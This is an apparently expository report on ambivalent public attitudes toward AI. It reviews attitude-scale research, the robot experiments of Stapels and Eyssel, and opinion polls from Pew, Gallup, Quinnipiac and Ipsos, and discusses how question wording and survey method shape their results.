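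Psychologists long assumed that mixed attitudes are weak and predict behavior poorly. Laura Wallace and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that this holds only for people who think they know a lot about the subject. Among people who think they know little, mixed attitudes predicted behavior as well as clear-cut ones did. If this applies to AI, a person who feels poorly informed and has mixed views may act on them as consistently as a convinced supporter or opponent. In a study of physicians by Sophia Maier and colleagues, ambivalence about AI helped explain what the physicians intended to do, beyond what one-sided attitudes explained.

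### One dimension or two

Psychologists have published some scales of attitudes to AI that add all the answers into one score and others that keep the positive and negative answers apart. Each team has statistics to support its choice.

Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway of the University of Chester created the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale. They used themes from earlier surveys to write 16 positive and 16 negative statements, such as that AI is exciting or that it "might take control of people." *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2020) reports how 99 British workers responded to them in May 2019. After the researchers removed statements that fitted poorly, factor analysis sorted the remaining 12 positive and eight negative statements into two dimensions. A single dimension accounted for 48% of the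 variation that the statements had in common, well below the 85% usually required to justify one overall score.

Answers to individual statements show that the two dimensions can coexist. Of the 99 workers, 69 agreed that AI is exciting and 44 agreed that it might take control of people, so at least 14 must have agreed with both.

Later studies confirmed the two dimensions in new samples. *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) reports a survey of 304 British adults in which a two-dimensional model fitted the answers much better than a one-dimensional model. Cicero and colleagues (2025) found support for the same structure in Italian. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) also found two dimensions in a ten-statement version, tested on a representative British sample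 of 500.

Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2025) first tried to measure attitudes to AI with a single score. For *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, they gave 96 statements to 604 American adults in January 2024. About half the statements came from older questionnaires on robots, with "AI" in place of "robots." The researchers reversed the answers to the negative statements, so that disagreeing with a worry counted as a positive attitude. They then applied Rasch analysis, which assumes that all the statements measure one trait and differ only in how hard they are to agree with, and removed the worst-fitting statements step by step. When 14 statements were left, all were positive.

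Krägeloh and colleagues started again and analyzed the positive and negative statements separately, because an inventory without any negative statements could not measure attitudes as a whole. This produced two scales of eight statements each. How much good a person sees in AI only weakly predicts how much that person worries, since the correlation between the scales was −0.29 and they share only about 8% of their variation.

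Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, took the opposite view, that acceptance and fear may be two ends of one spectrum. They also argued that several separate scores make a scale harder to use and interpret. Their questionnaire, ATTARI-12, has six positive and six negative statements covering what people think of AI, how they feel about it and how they would act toward it. A model with one dimension fitted the answers of 490 Americans poorly, but it fitted well once the researchers added a second factor for whatever the negative statements had in common beyond the general attitude. The general attitude accounted for 79% of the variation that the statements shared, and the second factor for 21%. Stein and colleagues treated the second factor as an effect of wording and kept a single score.

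| Scale | Respondents | Dimensions in the final scale | Correlation between positive and negative attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Attitudes scale, 2019 | 99 British workers | Two | −0.59 |
| General Attitudes scale, 2021 | 304 British adults | Two | −0.40 |
| AI Attitudes Inventory, 2024 | 604 American adults | Two | −0.29 |
| ATTARI-12 | 490 American adults | One, with a wording effect | Single score |

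### Why the scales disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of statements. Schepman and Rodway collected statements about benefits and concerns, which often deal with different things. A person can believe both that AI will create economic opportunities and that organizations use it to spy on people. Stein and colleagues wanted to cover the range from aversion to enthusiasm, and they dropped statements about narrower targets. General statements leave less room for mixed answers. If a questionnaire asks people whether they like AI and then whether they would rather avoid it, most will say yes to one and no to the other.

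A scale also needs several negative statements to detect a separate negative dimension, because factor analysis identifies dimensions from answers that vary together. The first version of the scale in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)* (Grassini, 2023) had five statements, only one of which was reverse-scored, too few to form a dimension of its own.

The teams also interpreted similar patterns differently. In both British and American data, the negative statements had something in common that the positive ones lacked. Schepman and Rodway called it a negative attitude and Stein and colleagues called it a wording effect, but statistics alone can't show which interpretation is right.

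Wording can produce a false second dimension. People who agree with almost any statement score high on both scales, and careless readers miss that a statement is negative. Both habits weaken the negative correlation between the two scores, so opposite attitudes look more independent than they are. The inventory's correlation of −0.29 may therefore understate how strongly enthusiasm and worry oppose each other. Krägeloh and colleagues suspected such an effect when all their negative statements dropped out, but concluded that wording alone could not explain the poor fit.

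Some evidence supports their view that negative attitudes are not simply the reverse of positive ones, because some characteristics are related to one but not the other. In their survey, more educated people had more positive attitudes, but education was unrelated to negative attitudes. White respondents were more negative about AI than Black respondents, though not significantly less positive. Schepman and Rodway found a similar split for trust. People who distrusted large companies had worse attitudes on both scales, whereas people who trusted others in general saw more benefit in AI but were not significantly less worried.

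People who reported more depression, anxiety or stress had slightly higher scores for both positive and negative attitudes toward AI. Krägeloh and colleagues suggested that distressed people may be more alert to what AI could do, good or bad. But some people may tend to agree with statements whether they are about AI or their own distress, which would produce the same pattern.

A better test would pair a positive and a negative statement on each topic, such as "people will stay in control of AI" and "people will lose control of AI," with a matching pair about medical benefits. If people gave nearly opposite answers within each pair but their views on control and medicine still varied separately, the two dimensions would reflect what people think about AI. If answers to all the positive statements were correlated regardless of topic, wording would be the more likely cause. Neither of the two-dimensional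 scales pairs its statements this way.

Even if enthusiasm and worry really are separate dimensions, most people could still be low on one or both, so a second dimension would not show that many people are ambivalent. Conversely, many people can rate both high even when the two are strongly negatively correlated, as with perceived risk and benefit.

These scales also measure fear of AI's power only crudely. The General Attitudes scale has one statement about AI taking control, and its negative score combines the answer with views on errors, spying and unethical organizations. The AI Attitudes Inventory covers harm to humanity, malicious use and manipulation of public opinion. Krägeloh and colleagues removed two statements about depending too much on AI because they thought hardly anyone could disagree that too much dependence might end badly. Removing them made sense for a scale meant to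 tell people apart, but it left the inventory without a direct question about dependence.

### Robots and staplers

Scales compare people with each other, while experiments can show more directly what people mean by a midpoint answer. In 2016, Iris Schneider and colleagues had people rate 29 pictures from a standard collection that psychologists use to study emotion. The pictures all looked neutral on a bipolar scale but differed widely when the researchers measured ambivalence.

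Julia Stapels and Friederike Eyssel, psychologists at Bielefeld University in Germany, suspected the same of attitudes to robots. Surveys had often described these attitudes as neutral, partly because average answers to bipolar questions lay near the middle. To test their suspicion, they needed something people really are neutral about. In a pilot study, 39 students in Cologne rated several words and pictures from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). "Robot" averaged 4.03 and "stapler" 4.10, close enough for a comparison.

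For the main experiment, Stapels and Eyssel recruited 50 people on the Bielefeld campus and dropped five who failed a final check on answer quality. The remaining 45 included 42 students and 35 women, and the average age was 22. Everyone rated both robots and staplers. They first gave a bipolar rating and said how boring or exciting each was, as a measure of arousal. Then they answered the three questions on felt ambivalence. To measure objective ambivalence, the experiment had them rate the positive aspects while ignoring the negative ones, and then do the reverse.

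| Average rating | Robots | Staplers |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar rating (1 negative, 9 positive) | 5.89 | 5.80 |
| Objective ambivalence | 4.31 | 2.34 |
| Felt ambivalence (1 to 9) | 5.70 | 2.99 |
| Arousal (1 boring, 9 exciting) | 6.24 | 3.53 |

On the bipolar question, participants rated robots and staplers practically the same. Failing to find a difference in a small sample proves little, so Stapels and Eyssel used a test designed to show similarity, which indicated that any real difference was smaller than one point. Yet participants were clearly more ambivalent about robots than about staplers on both other measures, by 1.4 standard deviations for felt ambivalence and 0.5 for objective ambivalence.

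The experiment strongly supports the narrow conclusion that the same bipolar rating can conceal very different attitudes. Its other results are less certain. The midpoint of a nine-point scale is 5, so these participants were mildly positive about both objects rather than exactly neutral. Stapels and Eyssel attributed the higher arousal to ambivalence, but a person may find robots more exciting than staplers without feeling any conflict. Almost any new technology would probably provoke more ambivalence than a stapler, so the comparison cannot show that robots provoke an unusual amount. Individual scores for objective ambivalence also varied widely, so some participants were much less ambivalent about robots than the average suggests.

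### A more independent robot

Stapels and Eyssel's other experiment is more relevant to the fear of powerful AI, because it varied how much a robot could do without orders. They expected that a more autonomous robot would seem both more useful and more threatening, and so make people more ambivalent.

They recruited 200 students at Bielefeld and kept the 163 who passed two attention checks. Each student saw a picture of VIVA, a planned household robot about as tall as a primary school child, and read one of two descriptions. In the first, VIVA moved, looked around and suggested activities only on command. In the second, it did these things on its own and drove to its charging station without being told. In a short scene that followed, the student came home and wanted to relax. The less autonomous VIVA waited for its name and an order to play music, while the more autonomous one noticed a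 nod, offered help and proposed a playlist.

The students then listed their positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home. Stapels and Eyssel calculated objective ambivalence by putting the number of each into the formula. The average was 2.12 for the less autonomous robot and 2.02 for the more autonomous one, so autonomy made no detectable difference. The researchers acknowledged that counting thoughts is a crude method. Five strong hopes and five trivial complaints give the same score as five strong hopes and five serious fears.

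Participants felt more ambivalent about the more autonomous robot, at 4.27 compared with 3.96 on a seven-point scale. Stapels and Eyssel reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.018. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When Stapels and Eyssel controlled for technology commitment, meaning how ready and able people feel to deal with new technology, the p-value rose to 0.078 and the effect was no longer significant.

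The p-value of 0.018 matches a test of autonomy and technology commitment together. Comparing the two averages alone gives a p-value of about 0.09, or just under 0.05 if only an increase counts. The evidence that autonomy makes people feel more torn was therefore borderline before the researchers controlled for anything, so technology commitment doesn't seem to explain the effect away. Technology commitment had a small effect of its own, as students who were more comfortable with technology felt slightly less conflict (a correlation of −0.17).

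The experiment may have missed a real effect because the two robots were too similar. Students rated the less independent version of VIVA 4.18 out of 7 for autonomy and the more independent version 4.55. Offering to play music is also a very mild form of independence, and students found the robot that did this more likable than the one that waited for orders.

Only 43 of the 163 students were willing to live with VIVA, but 121 wanted to meet it in another study. Each extra point of felt ambivalence went with 45% higher odds of refusing to live with the robot, but had no clear relation to interest in meeting it. Stapels and Eyssel concluded that ambivalent people may be curious about a robot but reluctant to make it part of their lives, which fits the earlier research on avoidance. However, the analysis did not account for how much each student liked the robot overall. The students listed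 more negative thoughts than positive ones, so those who felt most torn may have been those with the worst opinion of VIVA.

In their lists, the students most often hoped for help with everyday tasks (241 mentions), followed by companionship (92). Of 576 negative thoughts, 143 were about privacy and data security and 81 about losing one's own autonomy, for example by coming to depend on the robot. Only 22 described the robot as a real threat, for instance because it might become autonomous. Some hopes and fears were about the same feature. The students thought a companion might relieve loneliness but might also replace human contact. Remembering its owner's habits makes a robot both more helpful and more intrusive.

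Stapels and Eyssel took this as a sign that potential users are not afraid of a robot apocalypse. That seems right for VIVA, but the students answered a question about a small robot in their own home, where human extinction is unlikely to come to mind. Their answers are weak evidence of how they would regard a much more capable system controlled by a company or an army. The lists also show only how often a worry occurred to people, not how much it frightened them.

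### Machines with minds

Dang and Liu (2021), in *Robots are friends as well as foes*, varied robots' mental abilities, a factor closer to the source of the fear. They described robots with high or low abilities to American and Chinese participants, and measured how far people saw the robots as allies and as enemies. The robots with high abilities could feel, express themselves and plan their actions. People were more ambivalent about these than about the robots with low abilities, and Americans were more ambivalent than Chinese participants.

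This result supports the idea, which Stapels and Eyssel could not confirm, that a more capable machine attracts both stronger hopes and stronger fears. The effect may have been clearer here because a robot with a mind is a bigger advance over an ordinary machine than a robot that suggests music. But someone might fear a robot because it can plan and pursue its own goals, which relates to loss of control, or feel uneasy because its feelings make it seem almost human, which has little to do with control. An experiment that changes both abilities at once cannot separate these reactions.

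The difference between countries could also explain some regional patterns in polls. On a bipolar question, a country can look less enthusiastic because its people see less good in AI, or because they see as much good but more harm. Greater ambivalence among Americans would fit the second explanation, at least for robots, but one experiment with two nationalities is too little evidence to settle the matter.

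### From household robots to powerful AI

These robot experiments can't show how many people have mixed feelings about AI, because Stapels and Eyssel's participants were mostly young women at one German university and the experiments took place before ChatGPT. Small student samples can still expose a flaw in a measurement method. If a bipolar scale can hide ambivalence in 45 people in Bielefeld, pollsters can't assume that it reveals ambivalence in a national sample. Showing how common the problem is requires separate questions and much larger samples.

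The behavioral results transfer less easily, because people can decline to buy a household robot. Schepman and Rodway point out that companies and governments make many of the decisions about adopting AI, and that individuals have less choice than they do over a laptop or a phone. Someone who is torn about VIVA can wait and see, but that may not be an option with an AI system powerful enough to affect everyone, since other people will decide whether to build it whatever that person does. Avoiding the subject would then do nothing to reduce the danger, and people might have to relieve their discomfort in some other way.

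In *Exploring users' post-adoption use of generative AI*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 530 users of generative AI, which produces text or images. They used structural equation modeling, which tests whether a proposed chain of links fits the answers. Ambivalence was linked, through trust in AI and fear of it, to both using AI more extensively and avoiding it. The strength of ambivalence's links to trust and fear depended on how transparent users found the technology.

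A mixed attitude therefore does not lead to one predictable behavior. The same person could rely on a chatbot for routine writing and refuse to give it medical records. That would help explain how AI use can grow while worry remains high, since people who use AI may still fear it. However, the survey cannot establish cause and effect. Ambivalence might make people fearful, or a frightening experience might make a satisfied user ambivalent. The survey also measured how people respond to tools they have chosen to use, which is easier to study than their fear of a system no one can switch off.

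## Concern and excitement in opinion polls

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since November 2021, in nearly the same words, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The question does not mention power or regulation, so it measures a general mood.

### Pew's question since 2021

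McClain and Park give the full series.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern grew by 15 percentage points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and early August 2023. During those months, the share of people who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. The newly concerned probably came mostly from the "equally" group, whose answer can reflect either strong mixed feelings or indifference. All the movement since 2023 could be due to chance. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, according to Pew Research Center's *American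 Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the margin for a change between two surveys is larger.

A change of wording cannot explain the jump. In 2021, Pew introduced the question with a sentence about "artificial intelligence computer programs" that recognize speech or pictures. Pew had dropped that sentence by December 2022, when the results were almost the same as in 2021.

ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks when Pew conducted the December 2022 survey. By the following August, Americans had had months to try it and had also heard the call for a pause and the warning about extinction. Pew's totals cannot separate the effect of using the technology from that of reading about its dangers.

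In Ipsos surveys across many countries, the share of people who said that products and services using AI made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI. The share has stayed close to half since then. Ipsos changes its list of countries from year to year, which makes the comparison less exact, but American politics alone is unlikely to explain a rise that large.

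### Young and middle-aged Americans change places

Pew's national figure has been flat since 2023 partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. The table shows the share of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
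| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023, adults under 30 were much less concerned than those aged 50 to 64, but by 2026 they were more concerned. Results for age groups are less precise than the national ones, but chance is unlikely to explain changes this large. If each group had 500 people each year, the margin of error for the change between the two years would be about 6 points, and concern among 50-to-64-year-olds fell by 12. The people in each group also changed, since a 29-year-old in 2023 had left the youngest group by 2026, but that could explain only a little of the reversal.

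Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, reports a similar shift among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Among all adults, Gallup's trend looks different from Pew's. The share holding that view fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, while Pew asks how people feel about its spread. Perhaps people who found chatbots useful judged AI less harshly for a while but stayed worried.

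Jobs are the usual explanation for young people's gloom about AI, but expecting fewer jobs is not enough to make a group more concerned. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among those aged 50 to 64, 72% expected the same, slightly more than in 2024, yet this group had become less concerned about AI. The prospect of fewer jobs may worry people more when they have most of their working lives ahead of them.

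In a March 2026 survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll, 81% of people born from 1997 to 2008 expected AI to reduce job opportunities, a higher share than in any older generation. But 26% of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 34% of employed people born from 1981 to 1996. Young Americans may worry less about losing their current job than about finding another, though these groups are small enough that the difference between 26% and 34% could be due to chance.

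### More use, worse opinions

Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 2026, by dialing phone numbers at random. It repeated several questions from its April 2025 poll, so the two polls show how AI use and opinions about AI changed over 11 months.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyze data | 17% | 27% |
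| Have used AI to create images | 16% | 24% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more good than harm in their daily life | 38% | 34% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |

The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%, but the share who expected more good fell by only 4 points. The share without an opinion fell by 7 points, from 18% to 11%, so much of the increase may have come from people who had not previously made up their minds.

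Use of AI and worry about it could rise together because users stay satisfied while everyone else grows more hostile, or because users themselves become more critical. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so the trend cannot show which happened. In the March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were far more likely to be excited about it than people who said they knew hardly anything (44% compared with 12%), and also more likely to be very concerned (50% compared with 31%). Greater self-rated knowledge seems to go with both stronger excitement and stronger concern.

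Use can also grow without trust. 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same share as a year earlier. People can still get some use out of a tool they do not trust if they check its results. In Britain, half of the public use AI tools they do not fully trust, and 74% would not rely on AI's output without checking it, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

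The March poll also found some optimism. On health care, 43% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 45% expected more harm than good. Men were considerably more positive than women. In households earning over $200,000 a year, 52% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% in households earning under $50,000. People who use AI in well-paid office work may see more of its benefits, but income is correlated with education and other factors that could also explain the difference.

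Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern in separate questions and found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Three months later, Pew asked a three-way question, and only 9% were mainly excited. Excitement appears several times more common when people do not have to choose between the two feelings.

### Excited regions and nervous regions

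Ipsos also asks separately whether products and services using AI make people excited and whether they make them nervous. Its *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) gives the average share of people in each region who say yes to each, and the results show why asking separately matters for comparing countries.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
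| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Europeans were no more nervous than people in the Asia-Pacific region, but they were much less excited. A question that put nervousness and excitement at opposite ends of one scale would make Europeans' lower excitement look like greater fear. North Americans differed from people in the Asia-Pacific region on both measures.

Britain looks more like North America than like the rest of Europe. 62% of Britons were nervous and 29% were excited, the latter down 8 points from 2025. The share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38%. Ipsos suggested that AI had not lived up to the hype, and some survey answers are consistent with that. Only 35% of Britons said AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, compared with an average of 54% across the 32 countries. British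 workers were also less likely to say that AI had saved them time.

In Ipsos' 2025 survey, people in Indonesia and China were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half were nervous, according to Stanford HAI. More than 80% of Indonesians expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. In India, however, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest increase in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by 2. In 2026, the share of people who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos had also surveyed in 2025.

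### Testing the explanations for national differences

Survey evidence is mixed on the popular explanation that people in emerging economies welcome AI because they expect to gain from growth, while people in rich countries have more to lose. The Ipsos averages for Asia and Latin America seem to support it, but a larger survey with different methods does not.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's question from 25 countries. The median shares were 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited than concerned. In early 2025, interviewers surveyed people by phone in 13 of the countries and face to face in ten. Respondents in Australia and the United States mostly answered through randomly selected online panels, and the US survey took place in June.

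Americans and Italians were the most concerned, at 50%, followed by Brazilians at 48%. Sweden, Germany and Japan were all at 31% or below. The World Bank classifies nine of the 25 countries as middle-income and 16 as high-income. On average, about 16% of people in both groups were mainly excited, while 32% in the middle-income countries and 36% in the high-income ones were mainly concerned. The gap in concern shrinks to about two points when people who gave no answer are excluded.

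The two surveys are far apart on Indonesia, where only 14% of people told Pew's interviewers that they were more excited than concerned, and 32% said the reverse. The questions differ, but the samples probably matter too. Ipsos recruits mostly from online panels, which in poorer countries tend to miss older, rural and less educated people. Stanford HAI gives the same warning about another online survey, in which the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited. In Brazil, 32% of adults under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 60% of those aged 50 and over. A sample with too many young, connected Brazilians would make the country look much more enthusiastic about AI than it is.

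Low concern can also mean different things. In South Korea only 16% were mainly concerned, because 61% chose the middle answer. In India the figure was 19%, but about a quarter of Indians gave no answer, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI.

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the summary of its 2025 survey, offers another explanation, linking excitement to economic outlook. This may well be right, but it is nearly circular if that outlook includes what people expect AI to do to the economy, because a person who expects AI to make the country richer already has a favorable opinion of AI. A better test would use an independent measure, such as confidence in the economy before anyone mentioned AI.

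Ignorance doesn't explain concern either. In many countries, Poushter and colleagues found more excitement among the people who had heard the most about AI. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This pattern doesn't hold consistently between countries. People in richer countries have generally heard more about AI (the correlation with income per person is 0.81). Japan is both well informed and fairly calm, but Americans tied for the most concerned even though 47% of them had heard a lot about AI, a far higher share than in most of the countries surveyed.

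Trust in government predicts concern somewhat better. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between the share who trust their own country to regulate AI effectively and the share who are mainly concerned is about −0.5, or about −0.4 without India, where trust is exceptionally high at 89%. Greeks had little trust (22%) and a lot of concern (47%), while Israelis had a lot of trust and little concern. Australia and Canada don't fit the pattern, since nearly two-thirds of people there trusted their governments but nearly half were mainly concerned. Causation could also run the other way, because people who like AI may see less for a regulator to get wrong.

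Concern varied with age more within countries than between them. Older adults were more concerned than younger ones in most of the countries surveyed, yet concern was low in Japan, which has one of the oldest populations in the world. The United States stands out for the concern of its young adults. Among adults under 35, 47% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of Greeks, although the shares among those aged 50 and over were similar (54% and 59%).

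### Optimism about science

Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, looked for explanations in people's wider beliefs. They used an early release of the World Values Survey, which covered 40,960 respondents in 24 countries. Interviews began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country. Interviewers asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who chose one or the other, 57% said it was good.

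Flanders and Nungsari then trained a machine learning model to predict this answer from 287 other pieces of information about each person, such as religion, education, politics and trust. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better or worse. When the researchers analyzed the 24 countries separately, this question was at least sometimes among the ten most useful predictors in every country.

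The question about science was the strongest predictor only relative to the others. Given one person who thought AI was good and another who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the science question, it still did so 75% of the time, because other answers contained much of the same information.

The effect varied with the kind of country. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their people's values. In the ten more secular countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Sweden, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots were 14 percentage points more likely to think AI was good. In a mixed group of ten, including Kenya, Pakistan and Colombia, the difference was 8 points. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which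 are more religious and traditional, the researchers found no clear relationship.

Those last four countries also had the highest average approval of AI, at 66%, and the lowest optimism about science. Optimism about science is therefore better at predicting which Canadians like AI than at explaining why Indonesians like it more than Canadians do. The high approval is uncertain because many people in Indonesia and Egypt did not give an opinion, and those who did may have been better educated or more interested in technology.

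There are two other reasons for caution about the main result. People asked whether technology improves the world may already be thinking partly of AI. The questions about science and AI are also close together in the questionnaire, at numbers 118 and 121, so the first answer may influence the second. Flanders and Nungsari argue that the two judgments are distinct because AI raises its own problems of surveillance, autonomy and lost work. That is reasonable, but some of the connection could still come from the questionnaire.

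### One country, two results

In a 2025 Ipsos poll, Americans seemed evenly split on AI, with 42% agreeing that products and services using it had more benefits than drawbacks and 41% disagreeing. In a Pew poll that year, they seemed much more worried than excited, with mainly concerned people outnumbering mainly excited ones by five to one.

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven put an Ipsos question to 500 American adults, chosen to match the census, on October 30, 2025. Of these, 50% agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked people what they had been thinking of when they answered.

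Most respondents had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or medical devices, and some had imagined a futuristic AI unlike anything they used. How they judged AI mattered more than which AI they pictured. Most had considered only what it did for them, such as saving time or finding information. Another 36% had considered some effects on society, including lost jobs, surveillance and large companies taking most of the gains.

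| What people considered | Agreed that benefits are greater | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concluded that the two polls measured different things under the same name. Ipsos' phrase "products and services" brings to mind things a person buys or uses. Pew's "increased use" in daily life leads people to think about where the technology is heading. Someone who is happy with today's chatbots might not want AI to spread further.

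The 31-point gap in agreement between the experiment's two groups is far larger than chance would produce. It is less certain that opinion turned negative among people who thought about society, because that group had only about 180 people and the difference between 31% and 39% could be chance.

A larger problem is that people gave their opinion first and explained it afterward. Those who already disliked AI may have cited social harms to justify their opinion, even if those harms had not shaped it. A stronger experiment would randomly assign half of the respondents to think about their own lives and half to think about society before giving an opinion. Second Raven also never asked Pew's question, and its result was not very close to that of Ipsos, with 20% disagreeing compared with 41%. It shows that different ideas of AI could explain the gap between the polls, but not how much of it they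 explain.

Quinnipiac's March results do not fit easily into this account. That poll asked about people's own day-to-day lives, and 55% still expected AI to do more harm than good. Respondents may have included their job prospects or the fake videos in their news feeds, or the wording "will do" may have made them think of the future. In either case, asking people about their own lives does not reliably produce a favorable answer.

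### Answer options and question order

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026, while 39% said it did more harm and 9% more good. In Quinnipiac's poll, which asked about daily life and offered no balanced answer, 55% chose more harm and 34% more good. Critics outnumbered supporters by more than four to one in Gallup's poll and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. The comparison is rough because Gallup asks about AI generally, but the middle option seems to attract more optimists than pessimists. Pew's middle answer probably also contributes to its five-to-one ratio.

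*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys about AI, lists question and answer order among their known weaknesses. It also warns that setting benefits against risks can suggest a trade-off that respondents would not have made on their own. Pew guards against one effect of order by randomly switching the "excited" and "concerned" answers, but it always puts "equally" last. Survey researchers have found that people reading a list tend to favor the first options, while people listening to one tend to favor the last, which they remember best.

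This could distort comparisons between countries. In the United States and Australia, where most people read the question on a screen, 38% chose "equally." In the 13 countries where Pew interviewed by phone, the average was 47%. If interviewers in those countries also read "equally" last, some of the extra concern in the United States and Australia may come from the survey method. The method cannot explain all of it, because Italians answered by phone and were as concerned as Americans.

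The effect of question order is harder to correct for. In March, Quinnipiac first described AI as technology that lets computers do "tasks that humans typically do," including making decisions. It then asked people how excited they were, how concerned they were, whether AI was developing faster than they had expected, and how much they could trust it. Next it asked about AI's current impact, and then whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives. By then, people had spent several minutes considering reasons for doubt. They might have answered more positively if the poll had begun with time saved at work, but measuring the difference would require an experiment that randomized the order of the questions.

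## How many people hold both attitudes at once

Knowing how many people are worried about AI and how many are excited about it doesn't tell us how many are both. If 60% of a country is worried and 40% is excited, each person might feel only one of the two, or all the excited people might also be worried. Researchers have tried to measure the overlap by offering an answer that means "both," by asking about each feeling separately, and by sorting people according to their whole pattern of answers. Their figures for mixed or middling attitudes range from 11% to 69%, mainly because the studies count different things.

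### An explicit "both"

In April 2023, the technology news site The Verge and its parent company, Vox Media, surveyed a sample of more than 2,000 adults meant to represent Americans who use the internet. According to *Hope, fear, and AI*, 32% felt equally anxious and excited about AI's potential impact on society, 29% felt more anxious, 21% felt more excited, and 18% felt neither. The answers about AI's impact on people's own lives and jobs were almost the same.

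The trade publication HealthExec reported in *Anxiety edging out excitement over our AI-everywhere future* that 32% "are both." These respondents chose the answer "I'm equally excited as I am anxious," which leaves out anyone who feels both but leans to one side. A person who is thrilled about new medicines but slightly more anxious about jobs would belong to the 29% who are more anxious than excited. The answer also includes people who feel only a little of each. In principle, everyone outside the "neither" group could have felt some excitement and some anxiety, so the share with mixed feelings could be as high as 82%.

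This survey is more informative than most because its "neither" option keeps indifferent people out of the middle group. But many respondents knew little about AI at the time, and 43% had never heard of ChatGPT.

### "Equally concerned and excited"

The Pew Research Center's question has no "neither" answer, so a person who hardly cares about AI has to choose a side, answer "equally concerned and excited," or skip the question. Only 1% skipped it in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 37% who answered "equally" therefore include both people who feel strongly both ways and people who feel almost nothing about AI.

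Pew's figures show that some respondents can't have had much of an opinion. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) reports that in summer 2023, 10% of adults had heard or read nothing about AI, yet only 2% declined to say how its spread made them feel. So at least 8% reported a feeling about something they knew only from Pew's one-sentence description. The same calculation for December 2022 gives at least 14%. "Equally" is a natural choice for such people, though some probably chose "more concerned."

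The Verge's results allow a rough estimate of how many people in Pew's middle group have mixed feelings. Half of The Verge's respondents leaned neither way, and about two-thirds of that half said "equally" rather than "neither." If the same ratio held in Pew's group in 2026, about 24% of Americans would have mixed feelings of equal strength and 13% would be indifferent. But the ratio may have changed since 2023, as more people have tried AI.

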